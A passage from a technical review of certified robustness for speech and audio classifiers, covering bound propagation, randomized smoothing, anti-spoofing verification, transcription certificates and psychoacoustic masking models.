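The last step proves the bound without relying on sampling, since the surface might dip below the plane between the sampled points. The deepest dip must occur at a corner of the rectangle, at a point on an edge where the gap between the surface and the plane stops changing, or at an interior point where the two have the same slope. PROVER finds these candidate points by solving polynomial equations of degree four or less and checks them all.

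PROVER calculates five candidate planes for each bound because the plane closest to the surface does not always help the final proof most. One comes from points across the whole rectangle and four come from points in triangular parts of it. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so the program can adjust the weights to maximize the guaranteed margin of the correct label. In a small example from Ryou and colleagues, single planes prove only that the margin is at least −0.11, while the averaged planes prove that it is at least 0.01, which is enough for a certificate.

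### How quiet PROVER's perturbations are

Ryou and colleagues tested two networks on inputs that the networks already classified correctly. One recognises ten spoken digits with 83.6% accuracy, and the other recognises 35 words with 80%. An ordinary 16-bit sound file stores each sample as one of 65,536 levels, and the table includes a calculation of how many levels the attacker may move each sample if the loudest sample is at full scale.

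| Task | Planes | Limit on each sample | Limit in 16-bit steps (calculated) | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Single | −90 dB | 1.0 | 86% |
| Digits | Single | −80 dB | 3.3 | 70% |
| 35 words | Averaged | −110 dB | 0.1 | 75% |
| 35 words | Averaged | −100 dB | 0.3 | 46% |

Averaging helps more as the perturbation grows. At −70 dB, or about ten steps, it certified twice as many digits as single planes did.

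In the 35-word task, both limits are smaller than one 16-bit step. An attacker who had to deliver the network's input as a 16-bit file could not change any sample without leaving the ball, so the certificate would not cover any change that attacker could make. It does cover changes to unrounded numbers inside the software. As a share of all inputs, including misclassified ones, certified accuracy works out to about 60% at −110 dB and 37% at −100 dB.

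The networks were also much simpler than current keyword spotters. The 35-word network received audio at 8,000 samples a second, in frames of 1,024 samples with ten frequency bands each. A one-second word makes about eight such frames if they don't overlap, while the keyword spotter described in the first section has about a hundred frames with 64 bands each. PROVER is more sensitive to the number of frames than to any other feature of the network, because the errors in each frame's bounds carry over to the next. Ryou and colleagues showed this by cutting images of digits into strips and feeding them to an LSTM as frames. With the same limit on the change to each pixel, PROVER certified 91% of the images cut into four strips, but only 63% of those cut into seven.

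Run time depends heavily on the number of labels, because the proof compares the correct label with every other one. PROVER was faster on a four-layer network that recognises six physical activities from motion sensors than on the smaller speech networks. In a test on single image strips, PROVER took an average of 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 seconds with averaged planes. POPQORN, an earlier verifier, took 2,160 seconds, and Ryou and colleagues report that it could not handle the speech classifiers.

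Many newer speech models use transformers, which compare all the frames with each other. Ryou and colleagues expected their bounding planes to work for transformers too, but did not test any. Randomized smoothing can be applied to any architecture because it needs only the model's outputs.

### Matching voices

Developers usually train a speaker recogniser without a fixed list of labels. The recogniser turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that recordings of the same person have embeddings that are close together. To enrol a person, the system stores the average embedding of a few of their recordings. It then assigns each new recording to the enrolled person whose stored embedding is nearest.

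*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) argues that this design is unsuitable for smoothing certificates because it returns a label without a probability. The objection seems mistaken, since the certificate of Cohen and colleagues needs only a label from each noisy copy and estimates the probability from the votes. To avoid the supposed problem, the researchers smoothed an ordinary gender classifier, so their guarantee covers the speaker's gender but not the speaker's identity.

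*Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a paper on speaker recognition, then used smoothing as an empirical defence. The researchers found that the defence works only if the recogniser can already cope with Gaussian noise, so they trained theirs further to do so. Smoothing also worked well against L-infinity attacks, even though its theorem concerns the L2 ball.

In *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025) adapted and refined smoothing certificates for speaker recognition. The certificates cover recognisers with a fixed list of speakers and few-shot recognisers, which are given only a few recordings of each person. The researchers tested several models on VoxCeleb 1 and 2, two large collections of celebrities' voices, and describe their work as the first to certify speaker recognition.

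One way to certify the matching of embeddings is to average the embeddings of many noisy copies instead of counting votes. If every embedding has length 1, adding a perturbation δ to the recording can move this average by at most

√(2/π) · ‖δ‖₂/σ, or about 0.80 · ‖δ‖₂/σ.

The limit exists because the noisy copies of the original and those of the perturbed recording largely overlap, and the overlapping part contributes equally to both averages. Let d₁ be the distance from the average to the nearest enrolled speaker and d₂ the distance to the next nearest. The nearest speaker stays the same as long as the average moves by less than half the difference, so the certified radius is

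R = 0.63 · σ · (d₂ − d₁).

With d₁ at 0.4 and d₂ at 1.0, the radius is 0.38σ. Even if the two speakers had opposite embeddings, the radius could not exceed 1.25σ, and estimating the average from a finite number of copies reduces it further. The bound is this pessimistic because it uses only the embeddings' length. Assigning each noisy copy to its nearest speaker and counting votes can certify a radius of up to about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies.

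With either method, the certificate depends on who has enrolled. If someone with a similar voice enrolls, d₂ shrinks, and a previously certified recording may lose its certificate. Certification is therefore easier for a household assistant with three users than for a bank with a million customers, even if both use the same network.

In an access system the attacker supplies the recording, so nobody can certify it in advance, but a certificate calculated when it arrives is still useful. If the system accepts a recording with a certified radius R, it would also have accepted every recording within R of it. So if the attacker made the recording by adding a perturbation smaller than R, the system would have accepted the original too, and the perturbation did not cause the acceptance. The attacker may still have got in with a good imitation or a stolen recording.

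### Fake voices and random changes

A detector of fake voices has to withstand changes that don't fit in a small ball. A fraudster can play synthetic speech over a phone line, change its pitch or add street noise, and it doesn't matter if people hear the change as long as the detector accepts the voice as genuine. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* therefore introduces a method, PV-VASM, that bounds the probability of an error when the change is random. In a typical test, it does the following for each recording:

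1. Apply a transformation, such as a change in volume, with 20,000 random settings, and note the detector's score for the correct class each time. A score Z below 0.5 is an error.
2. Convert each score into exp(t·(Z − 0.5)), where t is a negative number. The result is above 1 for every error and above 0 otherwise, so its true average can't be lower than the probability of an error.
3. Split the results into 20 batches of 1,000, take the highest batch average, and divide it by 0.9 for safety. This is the bound.
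4. Estimate the chance that the bound is still too low, and reject the bound if that chance is above one in two million.

With t at −20, a confident score of 0.9 becomes 0.0003, while an error with a score of 0.4 becomes 7.4. A few errors can therefore raise the average a lot. They also make the results more variable, which affects the last step. If the standard deviation of the results equals their mean, the paper's formula gives a chance of about 10⁻²¹ that the bound is too low. If it is five times the mean, the chance is about 1 in 840, and the method rejects the bound.

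The researchers tested a detector built on Wav2Vec2, a large pretrained speech model, on 300 recordings from the ASVspoof 5 benchmark. The table shows the share of recordings for which they bounded the probability of an error below 1%.

| Random change | Certified recordings |
|---|---|
| Low-pass filter, cutoff 2.5 to 3 kHz | 99.0% |
| Volume, −10 to +10 dB | 98.7% |
| Volume, −10 to +20 dB | 89.3% |
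| Speed, 0.75 to 1.35 times the original | 84.0% |
| Pitch, up to 6 semitones either way | 61.3% |
| Background noise, SNR 15 to 30 dB | 38.7% |
| Room echo | 8.7% |

The low shares for noise and echo may reflect the method more than the detector. The average chance of an invalid bound was 24% for echo and 18% for noise, which the researchers tested with only 6,000 settings per recording. Many recordings must therefore have failed at the last step, whatever their true error rate. For pitch, the sampling was more than adequate on average and the average bound on the error probability was 35%, so the detector may well be weak there. The researchers acknowledge that loose bounds and poor robustness are hard to tell apart.

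They also report that 97.7% of recordings have an error probability below 1 in 100,000 under the low-pass filter. But 20,000 random settings cannot establish that without an assumption about how the scores vary. If one setting in 10,000 caused an error, all 20,000 draws would miss it with a probability of about 14%. The scores could then look perfect, and PV-VASM would report a tiny bound on the error probability, because it estimates the variation from the same scores using an approximation meant for normally distributed data. Counting errors requires no such assumption. If none of 20,000 draws is an error, the true error probability is below about 0.07%, with a one-in-a-million risk of being wrong. The results at the 1% level are therefore plausible, but those at 1 in 100,000 depend on the assumption.

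Even a correct bound is much weaker than a worst-case proof. If 1% of volume settings fool the detector, a fraudster who tries settings at random needs about 100 attempts on average, and one who can query the detector systematically may need fewer. A worst-case proof holds for every setting in the range it covers, however the fraudster chooses one. The probability also depends on the range the researchers chose, as the two rows for volume show. But PV-VASM needs no access to the detector's internals, and it covers echo and changes in speed, which move a waveform far outside any small ball.

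The method can also treat a speech generator as the source of randomness and bound the probability that the detector accepts one of its clips as genuine. The bound was 50% for Silero, 40% for f5 and 33% for ElevenLabs. After the researchers trained the detector further on a tenth of each generator's clips, the bounds fell to 6%, 23% and 20%. These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. But five of the six bounds after retraining do not meet the paper's own confidence requirement. The ElevenLabs bound, based on 3,000 clips, has an estimated 0.4% chance of being too low, which is small but thousands of times the stated limit. The improved figures also apply only to generators the detector was trained on, and a fraudster can choose a new one.

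### Waveforms, features and processed audio

Randomized smoothing certifies robustness to perturbations at the point where the noise is added, and audio classifiers have several such points. Park and colleagues added noise to the waveform, to the log-mel features, and to the waveform with further processing afterwards. They tested keyword spotting on one-second clips with 12 classes and classification of five-second clips of environmental sounds. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies. The percentages are the share of clips with a correct label and a certified radius above zero.

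| Where the noise enters | σ | Keywords | Environmental sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 0.02 | 92.10% | 65.53% |
| Log-mel features | 0.02 | 91.59% | 68.42% |
| Waveform | 0.0025 | 92.25% | 68.70% |
| Waveform, then clipping | 0.0025 | 80.05% | 53.70% |

On the environmental sounds with σ at 0.02, log-mel smoothing certifies about three percentage points more clips than waveform smoothing, but this is not a good reason to choose it. Its certificates cover changes to the features, and a σ of 0.02 on the features is not comparable to a σ of 0.02 on the waveform. The difference is also no larger than the variation between runs, which is about three points for the waveform result.

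Clipping replaces every sample above 1 with 1 and every sample below −1 with −1. This changes the classifier but not the certified perturbation set, as Park and colleagues explain in their theory section, although they write at one point that it changes the set.

They also measured how far processing moves the waveform from the clean clip, compared with the noise alone. For keywords, clipping made the change about 272 times as large, and rescaling the loudest sample made it 351 times as large. Most of this effect comes from how the experiment sets the volume. The software first scales each clip to a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 1, so the louder parts of the speech lie far above 1, and clipping cuts them off even without noise. At a ratio of 272, the change has about 68% of the norm of the speech itself. In a system that keeps its recordings between −1 and 1, clipping after such faint noise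 would alter very little.

The figure for the loudest sample doesn't fit the paper's formula, which restores the clip's original peak and would leave the change almost the same size. It does fit a program that scales the peak to 1, if the peaks of the keyword clips are typically about eight times the RMS level. By contrast, restoring the original RMS level after adding the noise altered the size of the change by less than 0.002%. This helps in deployment, where the software has to set the volume from a recording that may already contain a perturbation.

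Park and colleagues propose reporting four things for a certified result: the certified object, the change allowed to it, any later processing, and whether the result is a raw radius or an SNR. Their strongest keyword certificates apply to a one-second waveform at 16,000 samples a second with an RMS level of 1, allow perturbations within an L2 ball, and involve no later processing. The median radius is 0.064, or 65.92 dB as an SNR. The rule would be more useful if it also required the number of noisy copies and the length of the clip, because these explain most of the radii in the paper.

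### The price of a long recording

Combining the smoothing theorem with the definition of SNR shows why. Let x be a recording with N samples. The noise has a standard deviation of σ on each sample, so its typical L2 norm is σ√N, and its SNR is 20·log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / (σ√N)). The certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the lower bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label. Replacing the noise's norm with this radius gives

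certified SNR = noise SNR + 10·log₁₀(N) − 20·log₁₀(Φ⁻¹(p)).

The middle term is a penalty that pushes the certified perturbation further below the level of the speech. As with images, it arises because the noise spreads over every direction while the attacker needs only one. For one second of audio sampled at 16,000 Hz, the penalty is 42.04 dB.

The results of Park and colleagues provide a check on the formula. With σ at 0.0025 and an RMS level of 1, the noise SNR is 52.04 dB. If all 10,000 copies agree, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.20 and the last term is 10.10 dB. The formula then gives 83.98 dB for keywords and 90.97 dB for environmental sounds, which have 80,000 samples per clip. Both values match the published medians to two decimal places.

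In both tasks and at every noise level, the median radius is 3.2σ, the most that 10,000 copies can certify, so the median clip received 10,000 identical votes. The median radius is therefore limited by the number of copies and is a poor measure of the classifier. Ten times as many copies would raise the maximum radius by only 1.5 dB. Even 10,000 passes are practical only for small models, and Olivier and Raj could not run that many per sentence on a full speech recogniser.

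Park and colleagues attribute the 7 dB gap between their two tasks to the different energies of the waveforms. Both sets of clips have the same RMS level, so the extra energy comes only from duration. The environmental clips are five times as long, which adds 10·log₁₀(5) = 6.99 dB and accounts for the whole gap. The longer recording therefore gets a weaker guarantee against a steady hiss, even when the classifier handles both equally well.

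The same penalty applies to images, and is 51.8 dB for a 224 by 224 colour image. Image researchers rarely notice it because their images all have the same size and they don't report radii as SNRs. If the RMS pixel value is 0.5, a radius of 1 is equivalent to an SNR of about 46 dB. That is 20 dB better than the strongest keyword certificates, despite the larger penalty, because Cohen and colleagues used noise as strong as the image and accepted a large loss of accuracy. The strongest noise in the keyword experiment was 34 dB below the speech. Accuracy hardly changed even at that level, so the classifier could probably have tolerated more noise.

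Smoothing already seems to certify larger perturbations than bound propagation. For the median keyword clip with σ at 0.02, Hong and colleagues' rule for converting L2 radii gives a limit of about 0.0005 on the change to each sample. If the loudest sample is about eight times the RMS level, that is roughly −84 dB on PROVER's scale, which allows changes about six times as large as in PROVER's −100 dB test. The comparison is rough because PROVER's network had 35 labels instead of 12. Unlike smoothing's guarantee, PROVER's has no statistical error and applies to the original network.

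Real attacks are much louder than either limit. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations had an SNR of 30 to 40 dB. To certify a one-second clip at 40 dB with 10,000 unanimous votes, a developer would need a classifier that works in noise only 8 dB below the speech. Certifying the same clip at 30 dB, or a ten-second recording at 40 dB, would require a classifier that works in noise 2 dB louder than the speech.

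## Certification experiments on transcription

Randomized smoothing needs a model to give matching outputs for noisy copies of the same input, but transcripts of noisy copies of a sentence hardly ever match. In 2021, Olivier and Raj transcribed 100 copies of a recording, each with different noise 15 dB below the speech, and tried to take a majority vote. They typically got 100 different transcripts. When Park and colleagues described earlier certified audio work in 2026, they named no other study on transcription.

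DeepSpeech2 has a WER of 27% in mild noise. As a rough calculation, if errors were independent across words, a 20-word sentence would be entirely right in only about one copy in 540, which is why a vote on whole sentences fails. A vote on individual words can still succeed, because each word would be right in 73% of the copies.

### Voting on words

Olivier and Raj took the vote from ROVER, a speech tool originally designed to combine the transcripts of several recognisers. ROVER lines the transcripts up so that corresponding words share a column, and leaves a gap where one transcript has a word that the others lack. It then picks the most common entry in each column. In this invented example, every noisy transcript contains an error:

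| Copy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | do | not | open | (gap) | a | door |
| B | do | knot | open | (gap) | the | door |
| C | do | not | open | (gap) | the | floor |
| D | to | not | open | (gap) | the | door |
| E | do | not | hope | in | the | door |
| Vote | do | not | open | (gap) | the | door |

The vote returns "do not open the door", which none of the five copies produced. If errors were independent, a word that is wrong in 27% of copies would still be wrong after a vote among 15 copies less than 3% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because a mumbled word is hard to recognise in every copy. Voting also corrects few of the mistakes that the recogniser makes without noise, and DeepSpeech2's WER on clean speech was already 9.7%.

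Olivier and Raj therefore also trained the recogniser on noisy speech and tried speech enhancement, which filters out noise before the recogniser receives the recording. The filter removes some of the attacker's perturbation along with the noise added by the defence, and the defender knows exactly what kind of noise to expect. Both measures are compatible with the smoothing theorem.

### Attacks on the smoothed recogniser

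To test the defence, Olivier and Raj adapted strong existing attacks to it, including one designed to be imperceptible. A targeted attack makes the system output a sentence the attacker chooses. Such an attack needed a perturbation with an SNR of 27 dB, or about a twentieth of the speech's amplitude, against the undefended recogniser. It needed 14 dB, or about a fifth of the amplitude, against the noise-trained defence with σ = 0.01.

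The text and tables of Olivier and Raj's paper give different values of σ, one 0.1 and the other 0.01. The smaller value is almost certainly right, because the noise was 10 to 14 dB below the speech. On a scale where the largest possible sample is 1, a σ of 0.01 means the speech had a root-mean-square level of about 0.03 to 0.05. A σ of 0.1 would mean a level of 0.3 to 0.5, and since the peaks of speech are usually several times higher than that level, the loudest samples would not have fitted on the scale.

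A perturbation at 14 dB is about as strong as the noise that the defence adds. Olivier and Raj conclude that their strongest defence withstands every attack that uses inaudible noise and fails only under very high distortion. That is a good result for a speech defence, but it is empirical, so someone could still find a quieter attack that works.

Newer recognisers cope with noise much better but are still not safe from attack. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked Whisper, a widely used recogniser that handles random noise and unfamiliar recordings well. Perturbations at 35 to 45 dB either ruined its transcripts or made it output a sentence the attackers chose. Tolerance of random noise helps smoothing, but the theorem's guarantee applies only if the developer also adds noise and takes a vote.

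The Whisper experiments also showed that multilingual models, which detect the language before transcribing, produce worse transcripts when the detector is fooled, and that this is very easy to do. A certificate for such a system therefore has to cover the detector too. Certifying the detector should be easier than certifying the transcription, since it picks one label from a list and ordinary majority voting works on it.

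### A limit on the word error rate

Olivier and Raj also prove a bound (Proposition 1) on the probability that the WER stays within a chosen limit when someone perturbs the recording. The proof needs only a small change to the smoothing theorem, which applies to any function that returns 0 or 1, as Kumar and Goldstein (2021) note in *Center Smoothing*. Here the function returns 1 if the transcript of a noisy copy has a WER within the limit. If a share p of the noisy copies passes this test, an attack can lower that share no further than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), the same bound that Cohen and colleagues prove for a label's share of the vote.

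This avoids the problem of 100 different transcripts, because they can all differ and still pass. It is hard to choose a limit that is strict enough to be useful but loose enough that most copies meet it. The table gives calculated values for a 20-word sentence with a WER of 27% in noise, again treating errors as independent substitutions. The last column is the largest L2 perturbation for which at least half the copies are guaranteed to pass.

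| WER limit | Wrong words allowed | Copies that pass | Largest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.2% | none |
| 10% | 2 | 6% | none |
| 25% | 5 | 54% | 0.09σ |
| 35% | 7 | 85% | 1.06σ |
| 50% | 10 | 99% | 2.44σ |

Any certificate of substantial size would allow the recogniser to get about a third of the words wrong. Training helps a lot. If it reduced the word error rate in noise to 10%, then 99% of noisy copies would have at most six wrong words, a limit of 30%.

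Even a 30% limit is too loose for commands, because deleting "not" from a 20-word instruction reverses it at a WER of 5%. WER counts every word equally, so no limit above zero guarantees that an attacker can't reverse a command if the command is long enough. At a limit of zero, the example in the table has no certificate. A certificate with a higher limit might be good enough for a service that makes old radio programmes searchable, where a few wrong words in each sentence do little harm.

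Two further gaps separate the proposition from a working product. First, computing WER requires the correct text, which a developer has for test recordings but not for a customer's live speech. Second, a bound on the transcripts of single noisy copies does not apply to the transcript that ROVER assembles from them. Suppose the speaker says "play ten old songs" and the transcripts of three noisy copies are "pay then old songs", "play then cold songs" and "pay ten cold songs". Each has two errors, but the vote returns "pay then cold songs", which has three.

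The vote can still be certified if the test examines its final output. Each run of the system then uses k noisy copies, all containing the same perturbation, so the theorem treats them as one recording k times as long. The total perturbation grows by a factor of √k, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor. With 16 copies per vote, the radius falls by 12 dB, to a quarter of its size, unless the vote raises the pass rate enough to compensate. Estimating that pass rate from 10,000 runs would require 160,000 transcriptions.

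### The certified size and the attacked size

Suppose, generously, that 99% of noisy copies meet the WER limit. With the noise 12 dB below the speech and ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second, the certified-SNR formula for speech classifiers gives

12 + 52 − 7.3 ≈ 57 dB.

Olivier and Raj did not certify their recogniser, but by calculation a certificate would cover perturbations with up to about one seven-hundredth of the amplitude of the speech. The attack that broke their defence had a fifth of the speech's amplitude, roughly 140 times the largest perturbation the certificate would cover. The certificate would also not cover the smaller perturbations that fooled Whisper at 35 to 45 dB.

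At the 57 dB limit, the proposition guarantees that only half the noisy copies meet the WER limit. A developer who wanted 95% of them to meet it would have to accept a smaller maximum perturbation of 0.68σ, or about 67 dB.

Adding more noise cannot close the gap, because the speech has to stay intelligible. Certifying a ten-second recording at 14 dB would require noise 28 dB louder than the speech, or 25 times its amplitude, even with 10,000 copies that all passed.

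The attacks suggest that the smoothed recogniser resists most perturbations between 14 and 57 dB, but the proof does not cover that range. Shamsaie and Modarressi have the same problem in spoken dialogue, and report a provable lower bound separately from a much larger empirical range. This seems the right way to present such results, as long as nobody quotes the empirical range as certified.

### Center smoothing

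Kumar and Goldstein designed center smoothing for models whose outputs are too varied for a majority vote. They mention audio-to-text systems as a possible use but tested the method on sets and images. The guarantee limits how far a perturbation of up to a given L2 size can move the output from that of the unperturbed input, so it does not require the correct answer.

The user has to supply a distance between outputs. It must be the same in both directions and obey the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two outputs can't exceed the sum of their distances to a third. WER fails the first requirement. Two edits turn "please open the door" into "please open a door now", which is 50% of the words in the first sentence but 40% of the words in the second. The number of word edits meets both requirements.

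The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. For transcripts, this is a sentence from which at least half of the noisy transcripts are only a few edits away. Suppose that, for every perturbation within the allowed size, more than half of the noisy transcripts stay within R edits of the original centre. Then the smallest ball for the attacked recording has a radius of at most R. It contains at least half of that recording's noisy transcripts, so it must include one that is also within R edits of the original centre. That transcript is at most R edits from each centre, so the centres are at most 2R edits apart.

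In practice, the method works from samples:

1. Transcribe a batch of noisy copies, and choose the transcript with the smallest median distance to all the others.
2. Transcribe a second batch to check that the ball around the chosen transcript really contains about half of the outputs, and abstain if it doesn't.
3. Transcribe a third batch, and measure the distance of each result from the chosen transcript.
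4. Find the distance R that covers a large enough share of the third batch for the ball to keep more than half of the outputs after the attack. For a perturbation of size σ, that share is about 84%, plus a margin for sampling error.

Choosing one of the sampled transcripts, instead of searching all possible sentences for the true centre, weakens the guarantee from 2R to 3R. In Kumar and Goldstein's experiments, each certificate holds with 99% probability.

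This guarantee is too weak for Olivier and Raj's transcripts. If 84% of the noisy transcripts of a 20-word sentence are within four edits of the chosen one, an attack of size σ can still change up to 12 words. Because edits are whole numbers, the factor of three makes three edits the smallest guarantee above zero. A stricter guarantee requires an R of zero, meaning that 84% of the noisy transcripts are identical, but in practice all 100 were different.

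The certified perturbations are no larger than before either. With 10,000 copies in each batch, the sampling margins limit the certificate to about 2.1σ, compared with 3.2σ for a vote on labels. For ten seconds of speech with the noise 12 dB below it, a perturbation of 2.1σ is 58 dB below the speech. Step 1 would also require about 50 million comparisons between pairs of transcripts, though a smaller first batch would greatly reduce this number.

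But center smoothing leaves the choice of distance open, and word edits may be the wrong choice for a voice assistant. The distance can be zero even for two different outputs, so a developer could set it to 0 if two transcripts trigger the same action and 1 if they don't. "Open the door" and "open a door now" would then be at distance 0, and "do not open the door" would be at distance 1 from both. If enough noisy copies trigger the same action, R is zero and the attacker cannot change what the assistant does. The method is then a majority vote on actions, and the simpler procedure of Cohen and colleagues gives a larger radius. Certifying the action seems the most promising option for assistants with a short list of commands, but it doesn't help with dictation, where the user needs the text itself.

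Layer-by-layer verifiers have not yet certified the transcription of whole sentences. *Towards Verification-Aware Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (Bukhari, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2025) states the property to be proved as a numerical bound, under which no network output changes by more than δ if no input value changes by more than ε. Its case study is waveform classification. A recogniser that scores the letters of the alphabet 50 times a second makes 500 classifications in ten seconds of audio. The bound guarantees an unchanged transcript if the top letter leads by more than 2δ every time. If the lead is smaller even once, the proof fails, even when either letter would produce the same word. If the recogniser also uses a language model, the proof must cover that step too.

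### Certifying single words

The more recent *What Was That Again?* (Cullen, Marchant and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a deployed recogniser has no correct transcript to check its output against, so its errors are hard to detect. Its "Two-Sided Atomic Audit" collects statistical evidence that a word belongs in the transcript and that adversarial alternatives do not. A "Rank-Based Tournament" then selects the winning sequence of words. The paper reports word- and sentence-level certifications for four recognisers with different architectures, and relative WER reductions of up to 55%.

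The audit accumulates "statistical wealth", a term from a kind of testing that works like a series of bets. In a simple version, which may differ from the audit's in detail, a tester starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the word "not" appears in at most half of the noisy transcripts. The money grows by half each time "not" appears and halves each time it is missing. If the hypothesis is true, the bets do not make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most one in 1,000. If "not" appears in the first 18 transcripts, the money passes 1,000 units, which is strong evidence that most noisy transcripts contain the word. The tester can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without fixing the number of noisy copies in advance.

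Evidence of this kind concerns random changes and gives no worst-case guarantee by itself. Cullen and colleagues call their mechanism "certification-inspired", and their abstract gives no perturbation set, radius or guarantee against the worst perturbation. In the abstract, a certified word is one that has passed a statistical test, which does not prove that an attacker cannot remove it, despite the word "adversarial" in the exclusion test's name.

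The 55% relative reduction in WER is a gain in accuracy, and it is the best result rather than the average. It would take a WER of 20% down to 9%. The method also lowered the correlation between the system's confidence and its WER, which is an improvement because the ideal correlation is strongly negative, with low confidence when the WER is high. Both results would be valuable to anyone who runs a transcription service, even without attackers.

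A test like this could become a certificate if the noise were Gaussian and the copies independent, because the smoothing theorem applies to the yes-or-no question of whether a transcript contains a given word. The certified radius would be small, however. If a tester decides in advance to use 18 copies and the word appears in all 18 transcripts, then with 99.9% confidence it would appear in at least 68% of all such transcripts, which gives a radius of 0.47σ. For ten seconds of speech with noise at 12 dB, that radius corresponds to a perturbation at 71 dB. The error risks of separate tests also add up, so testing 20 words at a 0.1% risk each gives a combined risk of up to 2%. Kumar and Goldstein describe the same difficulty in certifying large images pixel by pixel.

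Word-level certificates suit commands better than a limit on the WER does, because a developer could require them only for the few words that determine the action, such as "not" and "open". An attack could reverse a command by either removing or inserting "not", so the certificates would have to show that the word is present in one command and absent from another. This is presumably the purpose of a two-sided audit.

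The label matters because buyers will probably read "certified" as a promise. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper by an overlapping group of researchers, warns that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks. It adds that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes. A buyer told that a recogniser has word-level certification should ask which perturbations the certification covers and how large they can be.

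### The number of transcriptions

Certification takes thousands of passes, which Olivier and Raj considered infeasible for large recognisers. If a model transcribes ten seconds of speech in a tenth of a second, certifying one such recording with 10,000 passes takes about 17 minutes, and certifying a test set of 1,000 takes more than 11 days. A laboratory could run that test once, but a voice assistant could not take 17 minutes to answer.

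Sequential testing may reduce the computing time. Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein (2026), in *Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness*, use a small additional model to predict how an image will respond to noise, and stop sampling once the evidence is sufficient. They report needing a twentieth as many samples as traditional methods, with similar certified results and valid statistical guarantees. They tested the method on image collections, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on speech. If the reduction were the same for speech, the 17 minutes would fall to 50 seconds and the test set would take about 14 hours.

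Faster sampling would make transcript certificates practical to compute but, as with keywords, would hardly enlarge them. Going from 500 copies to 10,000 adds only about 3 dB, while the calculated certificate for a ten-second recording falls 43 dB short of the successful attack.

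## Models of hearing as a definition of inaudible

The 43 dB gap between the calculated certificate and the successful attack measures energy, which is a poor guide to what people hear. A perturbation set based on hearing would allow loud changes that the speech hides and exclude faint ones that people can hear. The best-developed way to define such a set comes from audio compression, where MP3 encoders use a model of the ear to decide which parts of a recording they can discard. Since 2018, attackers have used similar models to choose where to hide perturbations. These models separate audible from inaudible changes better than a norm does, but the set they define depends on the recording, the volume and the listener, and the certificates attempted so far cover only a small part of it.

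### Equal energy, unequal audibility

The ear's sensitivity depends on frequency. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, approximate the quietest audible tone with a formula that engineers usually credit to Ernst Terhardt. With the frequency f in kilohertz, the hearing threshold in decibels of sound pressure is

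3.64·f^(−0.8) − 6.5·exp(−0.6·(f − 3.3)²) + 0.001·f⁴.

The first term raises the threshold at low frequencies and the last raises it at high ones. The middle term creates a dip around 3,300 Hz, where hearing is most sensitive. The formula gives a threshold of about 23 dB at 100 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, so a 100 Hz tone needs about 25 times the amplitude of a 3,300 Hz tone to be audible.

Suppose a loudspeaker plays either a 100 Hz tone or a 3,300 Hz tone at 10 dB in a silent room. The 100 Hz tone is 13 dB below the hearing threshold at its frequency, and the 3,300 Hz tone is 15 dB above the threshold at its own. As perturbations, the two tones have the same L2 norm, L-infinity norm and SNR, so any ball that contains one contains the other.

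Whether a perturbation is audible also depends on when it occurs. If the loudest component of a recording plays at 96 dB, a 3,300 Hz tone with a thousandth of its amplitude plays at 36 dB. That tone is easy to hear in a silent pause, but a loud vowel could hide it completely. A limit on each sample is the same in both cases. The SNR is averaged over the whole recording, so in ten seconds of speech, an SNR of 40 dB allows a 10-millisecond click only 10 dB below the average level of the speech.

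Norms also exclude changes that people don't notice. Flipping the sign of every sample normally leaves a recording sounding the same, but the change has twice the amplitude of the speech, for an SNR of −6 dB. Raising the volume by half a decibel produces a change with an SNR of about 24.5 dB, which is larger by that measure than Carlini and Wagner's perturbations.

### Distances between features

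Comparing spectrograms instead of waveforms removes some of these errors. Flipping the sign of every sample leaves all the energies in a spectrogram unchanged, so the distance is zero, as it should be. But keeping only the energies discards phase, the position of each tone in its cycle. Within one frame, a click and a burst of hiss can have the same energy at every frequency and differ only in phase. Overlapping frames recover part of this information, because the click falls into only a few of them.

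Log-mel features lose more detail, and Park and colleagues point out that these features do not determine a unique waveform. Attackers can exploit a similar loss in MFCCs, a compressed form of log-mel features. *Disappeared Command* (Xu, Zhu and Yang, 2022) reports that attackers can find sounds that are unintelligible to people but have the same MFCCs as a spoken command. The feature distance between such a sound and the command is zero, so a certificate for a ball in feature space would guarantee that the recogniser treats the two alike, which is what the attacker wants.

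The logarithm distorts the distance further. If a hum in an almost silent band rises from 40 dB to 20 dB below the hearing threshold, it stays inaudible, but the natural logarithm of the band's energy rises by 4.6. Doubling the energy of a loud band, which many listeners would notice, raises the logarithm by only 0.7.

### The masking calculation

Masking is the effect by which a loud sound, the masker, makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. The MPEG-1 standard, which includes the MP3 format, provides a model for predicting it. Qin and colleagues use a simplified version:

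1. Cut the recording into frames of 2,048 samples, starting a new one every 512 samples, and apply a Fourier transform to each. At 16,000 samples a second, a frame lasts 128 milliseconds. Convert the energies to decibels, and shift the scale so that the loudest component is at 96 dB.
2. Find the maskers. A masker is a peak in the spectrum that lies above the hearing threshold and is the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands that match the ear's frequency resolution. A frequency of f hertz lies at 13·arctan(0.00076·f) + 3.5·arctan((f/7500)²) Bark. Add the energies of the two neighbouring components to each masker.
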